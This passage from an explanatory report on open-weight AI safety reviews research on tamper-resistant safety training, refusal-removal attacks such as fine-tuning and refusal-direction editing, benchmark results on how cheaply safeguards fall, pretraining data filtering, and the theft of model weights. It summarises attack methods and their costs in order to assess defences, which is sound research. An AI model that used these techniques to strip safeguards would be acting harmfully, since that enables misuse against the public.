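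The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops when a stronger open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one replaces it, so figures taken at release are the low points. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release. The lag also differs between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model in December, was 175 days behind at release.

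Mozilla's fitted curves suggest that the lag is closing. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months in those curves, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by about 0.3 months each month and reach zero in about 15 months. Few trends in AI hold steady for that long, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, so this is weak evidence that the lag will disappear.

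Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag closer to eight. The post adds that this correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. The lag is also uncertain because, as Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

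All these estimates compare the best open models with the best closed ones, and many people can't run the best open models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more chips for Kimi K3. On the scale Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Someone working at home is therefore further behind than the four-month figure suggests.

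A well-funded group could largely solve this problem by renting the hardware for the few days required. At $4 per GPU-hour, 64 chips would cost $256 an hour, though newer chips rent for more. Mozilla's set-up may also be larger than a single user needs. Another published guideline for running Kimi K3 starts at eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips and adds machines only for heavy commercial traffic.

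## Safety training designed to resist modification

Only safeguards built into the weights still protect a model after its release, so several research teams have tried to train models to resist later attempts to remove their refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal too expensive or laborious for most people to attempt.

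### How much resistance would be enough

Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, each of which is one update to the weights based on a small batch of examples. Ordinary safety training withstands very few steps. The Llama 2 chat model described earlier answered most harmful requests after four steps.

Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on at least about 5,000 examples for under $0.50, which gives a rough price per training step. If each step used eight examples, that is about 625 steps at less than a tenth of a cent each. At that price, a million steps would cost about $800, and a defence would have to withstand more than 12 million steps to raise an attacker's computing cost to $10,000.

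The cost of training a model from scratch limits how much protection this kind of safety training can add. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that no attacker will use a large fraction of the compute that pre-training took, because the attacker could then train a model with no safeguards instead. The protection also weakens over time, since published weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper. If computing became cheaper by a factor of 1.4 each year, safeguards that cost $10,000 to remove at release would cost about $3,600 to remove three years later.

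### How the defences work

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the software simulates attacks on the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and checks how unsafe the result is. It then goes back to the original weights and changes them so that the same attacks would achieve less. The quantity it tries to reduce is

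total = a × U(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. U measures how unsafe the attacked model is, averaged over the attacks, and R measures how much worse the model has become at handling harmless text. The numbers a and b set the balance between U and R. Without R, training could succeed by making the model produce only noise, which nobody can misuse.

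It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further updates. The team therefore treats the attack's change to the weights as fixed, even though a different starting point would have led to a different change.

The choice of U mattered a great deal. Earlier work had trained models to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps, but then the attacker recovered. They got better results by making the attacked model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps. They used this version to hide dangerous knowledge. To protect refusals, they trained the attacked model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

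Circuit breakers, another defence, act on a model's internal activity. The developer trains the model so that a harmful request produces activity at right angles to what the same request produced before, which leaves the model without the internal state from which it would normally write a harmful answer.

A different idea is to make the model ruin itself when someone trains it on harmful examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a method of this kind called SEAM. Let h be the direction in which changing the weights raises the model's error on harmful examples fastest, and o the same direction for ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights against h. For a small step of size s, the effect on ordinary tasks is approximately

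change in ordinary error ≈ −s × |h| × |o| × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two directions. If they point roughly the same way, the cosine is positive and harmful training slightly improves the model's ordinary work. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions, so the cosine is negative and each harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. With invented values of 0.01 for s, 1 for both lengths and −0.5 for the cosine, each step adds 0.005 to the ordinary error. If nothing else changed, 200 steps would add 1, which cuts the probability the model gives to the correct token by nearly two-thirds. In reality the angle changes as the weights move, so the damage could be larger or smaller.

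### What TAR's developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model in two ways, with different results.

TAR's best results came from hiding knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, a safeguard the next section covers. On the WMDP biology questions, the unprotected model answered 70.5% correctly, and guessing gets 25%. With TAR, the model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best older method, the model recovered to 61.3% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

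For refusals, the team ran five fine-tuning attacks and then tested the models with jailbreaks. The table covers the three versions built on the same Llama 3 model.

| Safeguard | Conversation score out of 10, before attacks | Attack success rate after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 63.9% |

TAR lowered the attack success rate by less than nine points and made the model noticeably worse at conversation. Circuit breakers did worse than ordinary refusal training. The TAR abstract's claim that attackers cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps fairly describes the knowledge result but overstates TAR's effect on refusals.

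Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR's protection varied against LoRA and some attacks whose settings differed from those in the rehearsals. They expect future work to fix this easily. But an attacker would probably try LoRA early because it is so cheap.

### Why the claims shrink under outside testing

Papers that propose defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues compared such claims with tests by other teams and concluded that the best defences resist only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the difference in units, because a step usually uses several examples. At eight examples a step, 400 steps is 3,200 examples. Casper (2025) put the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given a few months before the paper's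 publication.

At the price estimated above, several hundred steps on an 8-billion-weight model cost less than 50 cents. Volkov's five-minute job may have run that many steps, so a defence of this strength might not have slowed him down. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, which makes it easy to overestimate how well it works. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined published defences in several case studies and warned against relying on them in their current state. According to Kuo and colleagues, the results show that TAR and similar defences are brittle to simple variations in the attacker's fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, clearly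 defined attacks that they have tested rigorously.

TAR's developers revised their paper after this study appeared, and they thank five of the study's ten authors for discussions. The results above come from the revised version, so they reflect some outside criticism.

Weak tests also affect what developers do before a release. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarially fine-tuning it beforehand. They worry that without common tests, developers could pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

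### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model with a published defence added, including TAR and circuit breakers. For these five, the team used weights released by the defences' own developers, so a poor imitation of a defence can't explain the results.

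The researchers attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent a company that accidentally damages a model's refusals. Six used harmful examples in different forms, and one altered the model's internal signals while it was running. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

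The team discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to exclude models that comply but have become useless. Without this limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3 8B whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the limit for each of the 21 models. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Average scores varied only modestly with the type of harmful fine-tuning, from 0.76 to 0.84. Altering the internal signals was much less effective on models of this size.

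Four of the five defences did little to reduce these scores. A variant of circuit breakers called CRL left the worst case at 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without it. TAR did better, at 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight of the 27 percentage points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 0.10, and a developer is unlikely to release a model that scores so close to that.

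The released weights cover only one base model, so the team also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with the settings each defence's developers recommended. Four defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended chat models' average. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the attacks still reached an average of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama chat model and had no effect on the other two.

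### Larger models and weaker attacks

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on two larger models without added defences, using LoRA with 64 harmful examples and trying 30 combinations of settings. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version. Larger models can give better answers, which raises the score even if refusals are equally easy to remove, so these results don't prove that larger models are easier to tamper with. But they fit the earlier evidence that size offers little protection.

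Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether training data is a bottleneck for an attacker. In this experiment, 64 examples were enough to remove refusals, similar to the small numbers in the 2023 experiments, so data does not look like a serious obstacle.

Many defences were built to withstand weaker attacks than these. To give them a fairer chance, Hossain and colleagues designed a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. On Qwen3 8B, a defence called Booster cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The other results were weaker. Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model, and a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat model. The tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases.

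Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. The weakened attack resembles training on a customer's data that contains a few bad examples. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals has no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute the data.

The StrongREJECT scores in TamperBench had moderate to fairly strong correlations, from 0.54 to 0.71, with three other measures of harmfulness, so the overall result probably doesn't depend on one grader. However, TamperBench mostly covers small models and does not include models that lack dangerous knowledge in the first place.

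### Attacks that involve no training

TAR and SEAM protect against fine-tuning, but refusal-direction editing changes the weights without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested this edit against both defences in May 2026. They also tried forced openings, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer. According to the abstract, these methods raised the attack success rate on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

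The table gives the results for the edit alone on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, on three public sets of harmful requests.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13, then 85 | 5, then 97 | 7, then 97 |
| SEAM | 2, then 73 | 0, then 96 | 1, then 93 |
| TAR | 5, then 26 | 4, then 62 | 29, then 33 |

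SEAM provided almost no protection on two of the three sets. That makes sense because its trap depends on the attacker using gradient descent, which the edit doesn't use. Supplying the opening words had a much smaller effect on models of this size, usually adding less than ten points.

The success rates somewhat overstate what an attacker with one edited model would achieve. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they chose a single version in advance, SEAM's rate was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. When they chose ten in advance, the rate averaged 85% of the rate for all versions.

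TAR's numbers are harder to interpret because the paper's results are inconsistent. The rate on HarmBench is 33% in the table above and 77% in a later comparison that is supposed to use the same search. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model being worse at answering questions in general.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another 2026 paper, makes the same general objection. It argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights when manipulating prompts or internal activity takes much less effort or computing.

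### A defence against the edit

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, ART edits out the refusal direction and adjusts the model so that the edited version is bad at producing harmful text. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B, with ART alone and with ART added to the other defences.

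| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART reduced the success of the edit by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning, while TAR did more against fine-tuning than against the edit. Each defence protects mainly against the attack its developers trained it to resist. Combining TAR and ART helps against both attacks, but an attacker who picks the better method still succeeds two times in three.

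TAR's rate of 83% after the edit is also more than three times the 26% in the earlier table, for the same model and requests. The experiments used different set-ups, and the gap shows how much a reported rate can depend on the set-up.

ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On a Gemma model with about a billion weights, adding ART to ordinary refusal training raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered that share from 13.5% to 5%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested restores the protection the model had before the attack, and that durable safety will require removing the harmful knowledge.

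### Whether partial resistance deters anyone

A defence that an expert can break might still stop most people. Someone who has never trained a model may give up if the usual method fails, and each failed attempt takes time. Raising the skill required could therefore reduce the number of people who misuse a model, even when the computing remains cheap.

Sharing weakens this argument considerably because one skilled person can publish an altered copy for others to use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since the model's release. A defence may still delay the first altered copy for as long as a skilled person needs to break the defence.

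Software can also supply some of the missing skill. In TamperBench, finding an attack that worked on a defended model took an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings. At Volkov's prices, all 40 attempts on an 8-billion-weight model would cost at most $20, plus the cost of testing, and 30 attempts on a 70-billion-weight model would cost about $75.

Capable AI assistants could remove much of the remaining barrier. Preparing data, running a training job and fixing errors are ordinary engineering tasks, and AI companies are trying to build systems that do them. A request for help with fine-tuning looks much the same whether or not the purpose is harmful, so an assistant would often have little reason to refuse. If one did refuse, an attacker could use an open model whose refusals someone else has already removed.

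The argument about assistants is plausible but largely untested. The experiments described here measured what researchers achieved with automated searches, not how a novice with an AI assistant would fare against a defended model. Assistants also make mistakes that a novice may not notice, such as producing a model that never refuses but has lost most of its ability. For now, a defence might still slow a novice down by some days. But better assistants would reduce the cost of a newcomer's labour, which this report earlier estimated at about $1,600 for a 70-billion-weight model.

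Partial resistance is more clearly useful against accidental loss of safety training. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning raised the average StrongREJECT score of the undefended Llama 3 chat model to 0.35. With CRL, the score was 0.26, with almost no loss of general ability. A company adapting a model for its own customers isn't searching for settings that break the model's refusals, so even a modest defence can help preserve them.

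## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of training refusals

Fine-tuning on compliant answers and refusal-direction editing can remove a model's refusals, but neither will get useful instructions for something dangerous out of a model that never learned how to do it. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, either by training a finished model to lose it (unlearning) or by removing the relevant text from the training data before pre-training starts.

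### Unlearning often hides knowledge

One common unlearning method, representation misdirection (RMU), trains a model so that text on a chosen subject produces internal activity close to a random pattern, while other text produces much the same activity as before. The model then does badly on questions about that subject. Circuit breakers, which the last section described as a protection for refusals, work similarly when developers apply them to a subject.

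A low score after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still holds it but no longer uses it. Training the model further on unrelated text helps distinguish these cases, because unrelated text can't teach the missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* ran this test on models in which circuit breakers had suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a set of general encyclopedia articles, quickly undid the suppression. Models trained without the relevant text did not improve after the same fine-tuning. The circuit breakers had evidently left much of the knowledge in the weights.

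Safety training has the same weakness because it also adjusts a finished model. TAR hid knowledge more durably in its developers' own tests, but *Deep Ignorance* left it out of its comparison, partly because TAR takes a lot of computing.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in which documents were removed from their training data. Another language model listed 6,178 specialist terms from research papers related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage with more scientific text. A lighter version used a small classifier to restore the harmless flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced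 the share removed there to 5%.

The word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in the team's tests, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to training compute.

The team measured the models' knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, after finding that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. Because of this flaw, they dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The flaw probably affects the safety-gap estimates too, since the smallest Llama model's 57% is not far above 46%.

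The table shows the scores in percent. Guessing would get about 25% on either biology test.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Lighter filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the models' scores on the harder biology test close to chance and barely changed their general ability. However, the unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

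The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 research papers on the removed subjects, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice by training all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, and the team describes them as more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best methods applied after pre-training. The team designed these attacks itself and acknowledges that other attacks would probably work better.

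### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*Deep Ignorance* gives about 17 hours on two H200 chips for the attacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the total for all four runs, which makes about 8.5 GPU-hours each. A separate calculation supports their reading. The *Deep Ignorance* team found that its training took this much arithmetic:

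FLOP = 8.32 × weights × tokens

One attack requires 8.32 × 6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3.05 × 10<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One chip would take 8.7 hours at the speed the team measured during pre-training, 5.58 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

Maiwald and colleagues round the figure up to 10 GPU-hours and price it at $50. They treat this as the cost of undoing the filter, but the filtered models were still resistant when the attack ended, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

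| | Removing refusals from Llama 3 8B (Volkov) | Longest attack on a filtered 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 5 minutes on an A100 | About 8.5 hours on an H200, a faster chip |
| Price of computing | Under $0.50 | About $50 |
| Result | Refusals mostly gone | Knowledge not fully restored |

Filtering therefore raised the compute needed for an attack at least a hundredfold, but from a very low base. An attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500. The attack used roughly 0.05% of the approximately 15,600 GPU-hours that pre-training took, far below the large fraction that Tamirisa and colleagues assume no attacker will use.

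The same attack on a trillion-weight model would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $5,000 at $4 an hour, if computing time grew in proportion to model size and the number of tokens stayed the same. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them this way. As with removing refusals, expertise is probably a bigger barrier than price.

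Getting good training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The papers used in the attack came from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to obtain. By comparison, the earlier estimate for a newcomer removing refusals from a 70-billion-weight model was about $1,800 in total.

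An attacker would probably spend less than the $200,000, because that sum also paid for writing test questions. As with removing refusals, only one group has to retrain the model if it publishes the result.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents misses dangerous fragments in otherwise harmless ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from occasional phrases in them. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to learn much that is dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology.

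Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to about 30 times less computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and the model trained with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many. The RMU model caught up faster even though it was much worse at predicting medical text at the start, so a low score right after unlearning is a poor guide to how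 long the effect will last.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, again with medicine as the stand-in. Ordinary training moves the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step the other way on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. In simplified form:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − s × g

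suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × s × m

Here s is the step size, g is the direction that raises the error on ordinary text fastest, and m is the corresponding direction for medical text. The multiplier c sets the strength of the suppression and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

They then counted how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

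| Weights | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering did. RMU added little. Suppression caused some damage to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but much less than to knowledge of medicine itself. It caused very little damage to general knowledge.

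Even the best result is small in absolute terms. Training a model of about a billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or about two minutes on the hypothetical chip from the first section. The number of tokens needed to overcome document filtering did not grow with model size. These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested a larger model's answers to specialist questions.

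### Protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, but some leave viral data out of the training because the models might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues name Evo 2 and ESM3-open as examples.

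To test how long this safeguard lasts, the team trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving them out made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement.

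Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 14 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, and cost $47 to $79. This is the price of a recovery that the researchers observed, unlike the $50 for the filtered language model. It excludes the cost of finding the sequences, which is low because most are public.

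Recovery took more arithmetic for larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the amount required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Their figures give mixed support for this. Recovery took three to six times as much arithmetic for the model with 3 billion weights as for the one with 650 million, but the larger model uses 4.1 times as much arithmetic per token. Its size alone could explain the whole increase between those two models, without any extra resistance from the filter.

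The study supports restricting access to data. When the team removed data on only some virus families, the models got worse mainly at those families, apparently because they could not infer much about the missing families from related ones. Someone who wants to restore the ability needs data on the missing families, which is a bigger obstacle when that data is not already public.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

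A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 specialist questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. A search tool that fetches the text could have the same effect.

Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied text. Filtering and circuit breakers together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

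*Deep Ignorance* argues that a model with a search tool may offer limited extra help, because people could use the same tool themselves. This is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may find the right paper and still not understand it. A capable model can explain the paper and suggest what to do next. Filtering therefore seems most useful where the information is hard both to find and to learn.

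### Harmful behaviour that needs little knowledge

Filtering training data protects poorly against harms that need no specialist facts, such as abusive text. *Deep Ignorance* tested a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers. The paper suggests that filtering can keep out precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not a general willingness to behave badly.

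Developers may still want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject, so that it doesn't invent answers. Rathi and Radford found that the type of filter affects how well a model learns to do this. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with the strictest token filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

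### Why hacking is harder to filter

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in documents that a model can do without. It is poorly suited to hacking, because finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skills as finding and fixing one, including reading unfamiliar code and predicting what it will do. Ordinary programming material teaches those skills, so a filter that removed enough of it to prevent hacking would probably also make the model bad at programming.

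The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, seems to reflect this difference. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe curating and filtering training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Their priorities include shared filters for biological and chemical weapons and for child sexual abuse material, but not for cyber misuse.

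The gpt-oss tests support the same conclusion, since a lack of general competence caused most of the hacking failures. The closest thing to a direct test of filtering is Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro, where removing hacking-related data lowered the hacking score by less than ten points, according to Moonshot's unverified figures.

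## What changes when the weights are stolen

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can change them as freely as someone who downloads an open one. The copied model is still trained to refuse, but it lacks the developer's external safeguards. Unlike a downloader, the thief gets none of the software and documentation that developers of open models publish.

### What stays behind with the developer

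Much of a closed model's protection can sit outside its weights, as two Anthropic products show. In the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) says they are two configurations of one model with the same weights. Only vetted partners who defend critical software can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is for general use and adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where those safeguards are triggered, Fable 5 scores about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, and would only need to get past any refusals built into the weights.

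If people get around a model's filters, the developer can shut them out, but it can't do that once they have a copy of the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, which it could do because the contractors never had the weights.

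### What the thief still needs

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, interviewed 32 experts on security and AI for *Securing AI Model Weights*. It names only two things a thief needs in order to use a stolen model without restrictions. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At four tokens for every three words, a million words would cost less than $7. (RAND also gives a price of $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.)

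A thief working alone would probably pay more than that, because commercial services keep their chips busy with many customers' requests, while a single user would leave them partly idle. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the minimum set of chips estimated earlier would rent for $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day, which is a lot for an individual but very little for a government or a criminal group.

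The other requirement is the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know. RAND also thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

RAND's list leaves out the engineering. Someone who downloads an open model can usually run it with public software that already supports it, and the tools for removing refusals support published designs too. A thief may have to write or adapt both kinds of software, so the time that matters is

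time to an unrestricted model = time to get the model running + removal time

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long it takes to get a stolen model running. For an unfamiliar design, this step probably takes longer than removing refusals, which takes an experienced person hours and a newcomer days on a large open model.

Part of a closed product's usefulness comes from tools that developers build around the model, such as web browsers and software for carrying out long tasks. OpenAI attributed part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to a browser, so a stolen model could be less capable without such tools. Others can replace many of these tools, but know-how is harder to replace. A companion study, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explains that knowledge of how to build these models is spread across code, documents, conversations and people, so nobody can copy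 it as a single file. A thief might therefore be able to use a stolen model but not train its successor.

### Versions without refusals

Testers can't measure a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject if it refuses to answer, so developers keep versions that don't refuse, often called helpful-only models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several helpful-only snapshots, copies of the model from different points in training that lack its safeguards and harmlessness training. The company tested them alongside ordinary snapshots to track how dangerous abilities developed.

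Outsiders sometimes use versions of a developer's model without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Of the seven companies the institute compared, only Anthropic had run such a trial. OpenAI has also made a model that doesn't refuse, using gpt-oss-120b.

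A thief who takes a helpful-only version spends no time removing safety training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief copies a model on 1 March and needs ten days to get it running. A helpful-only version is ready on 11 March, while a version that refuses requests is ready on 13 March because removing the refusals takes two more days. The theft itself matters far more than which version is stolen, at least for a thief with the skill to train or edit a very large model. A less skilled thief would gain more from a helpful-only version, which also avoids the damage that careless fine-tuning can do to a model's answers.

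The date of the theft could matter more than the two days it takes to remove safety training. Helpful-only snapshots exist before the model's release, so a thief could have a new capability before any customer did. An open model would usually offer the same capability only months after the closed one came out.

Each extra version is also another file to protect. RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get to a model's weights, and one is to find an additional copy with weaker protection.

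### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups attackers into five categories by the resources and skill behind an operation, then defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching category and every category below it. For level 5, RAND claims only that a system could plausibly stop most attackers in the top category.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
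|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
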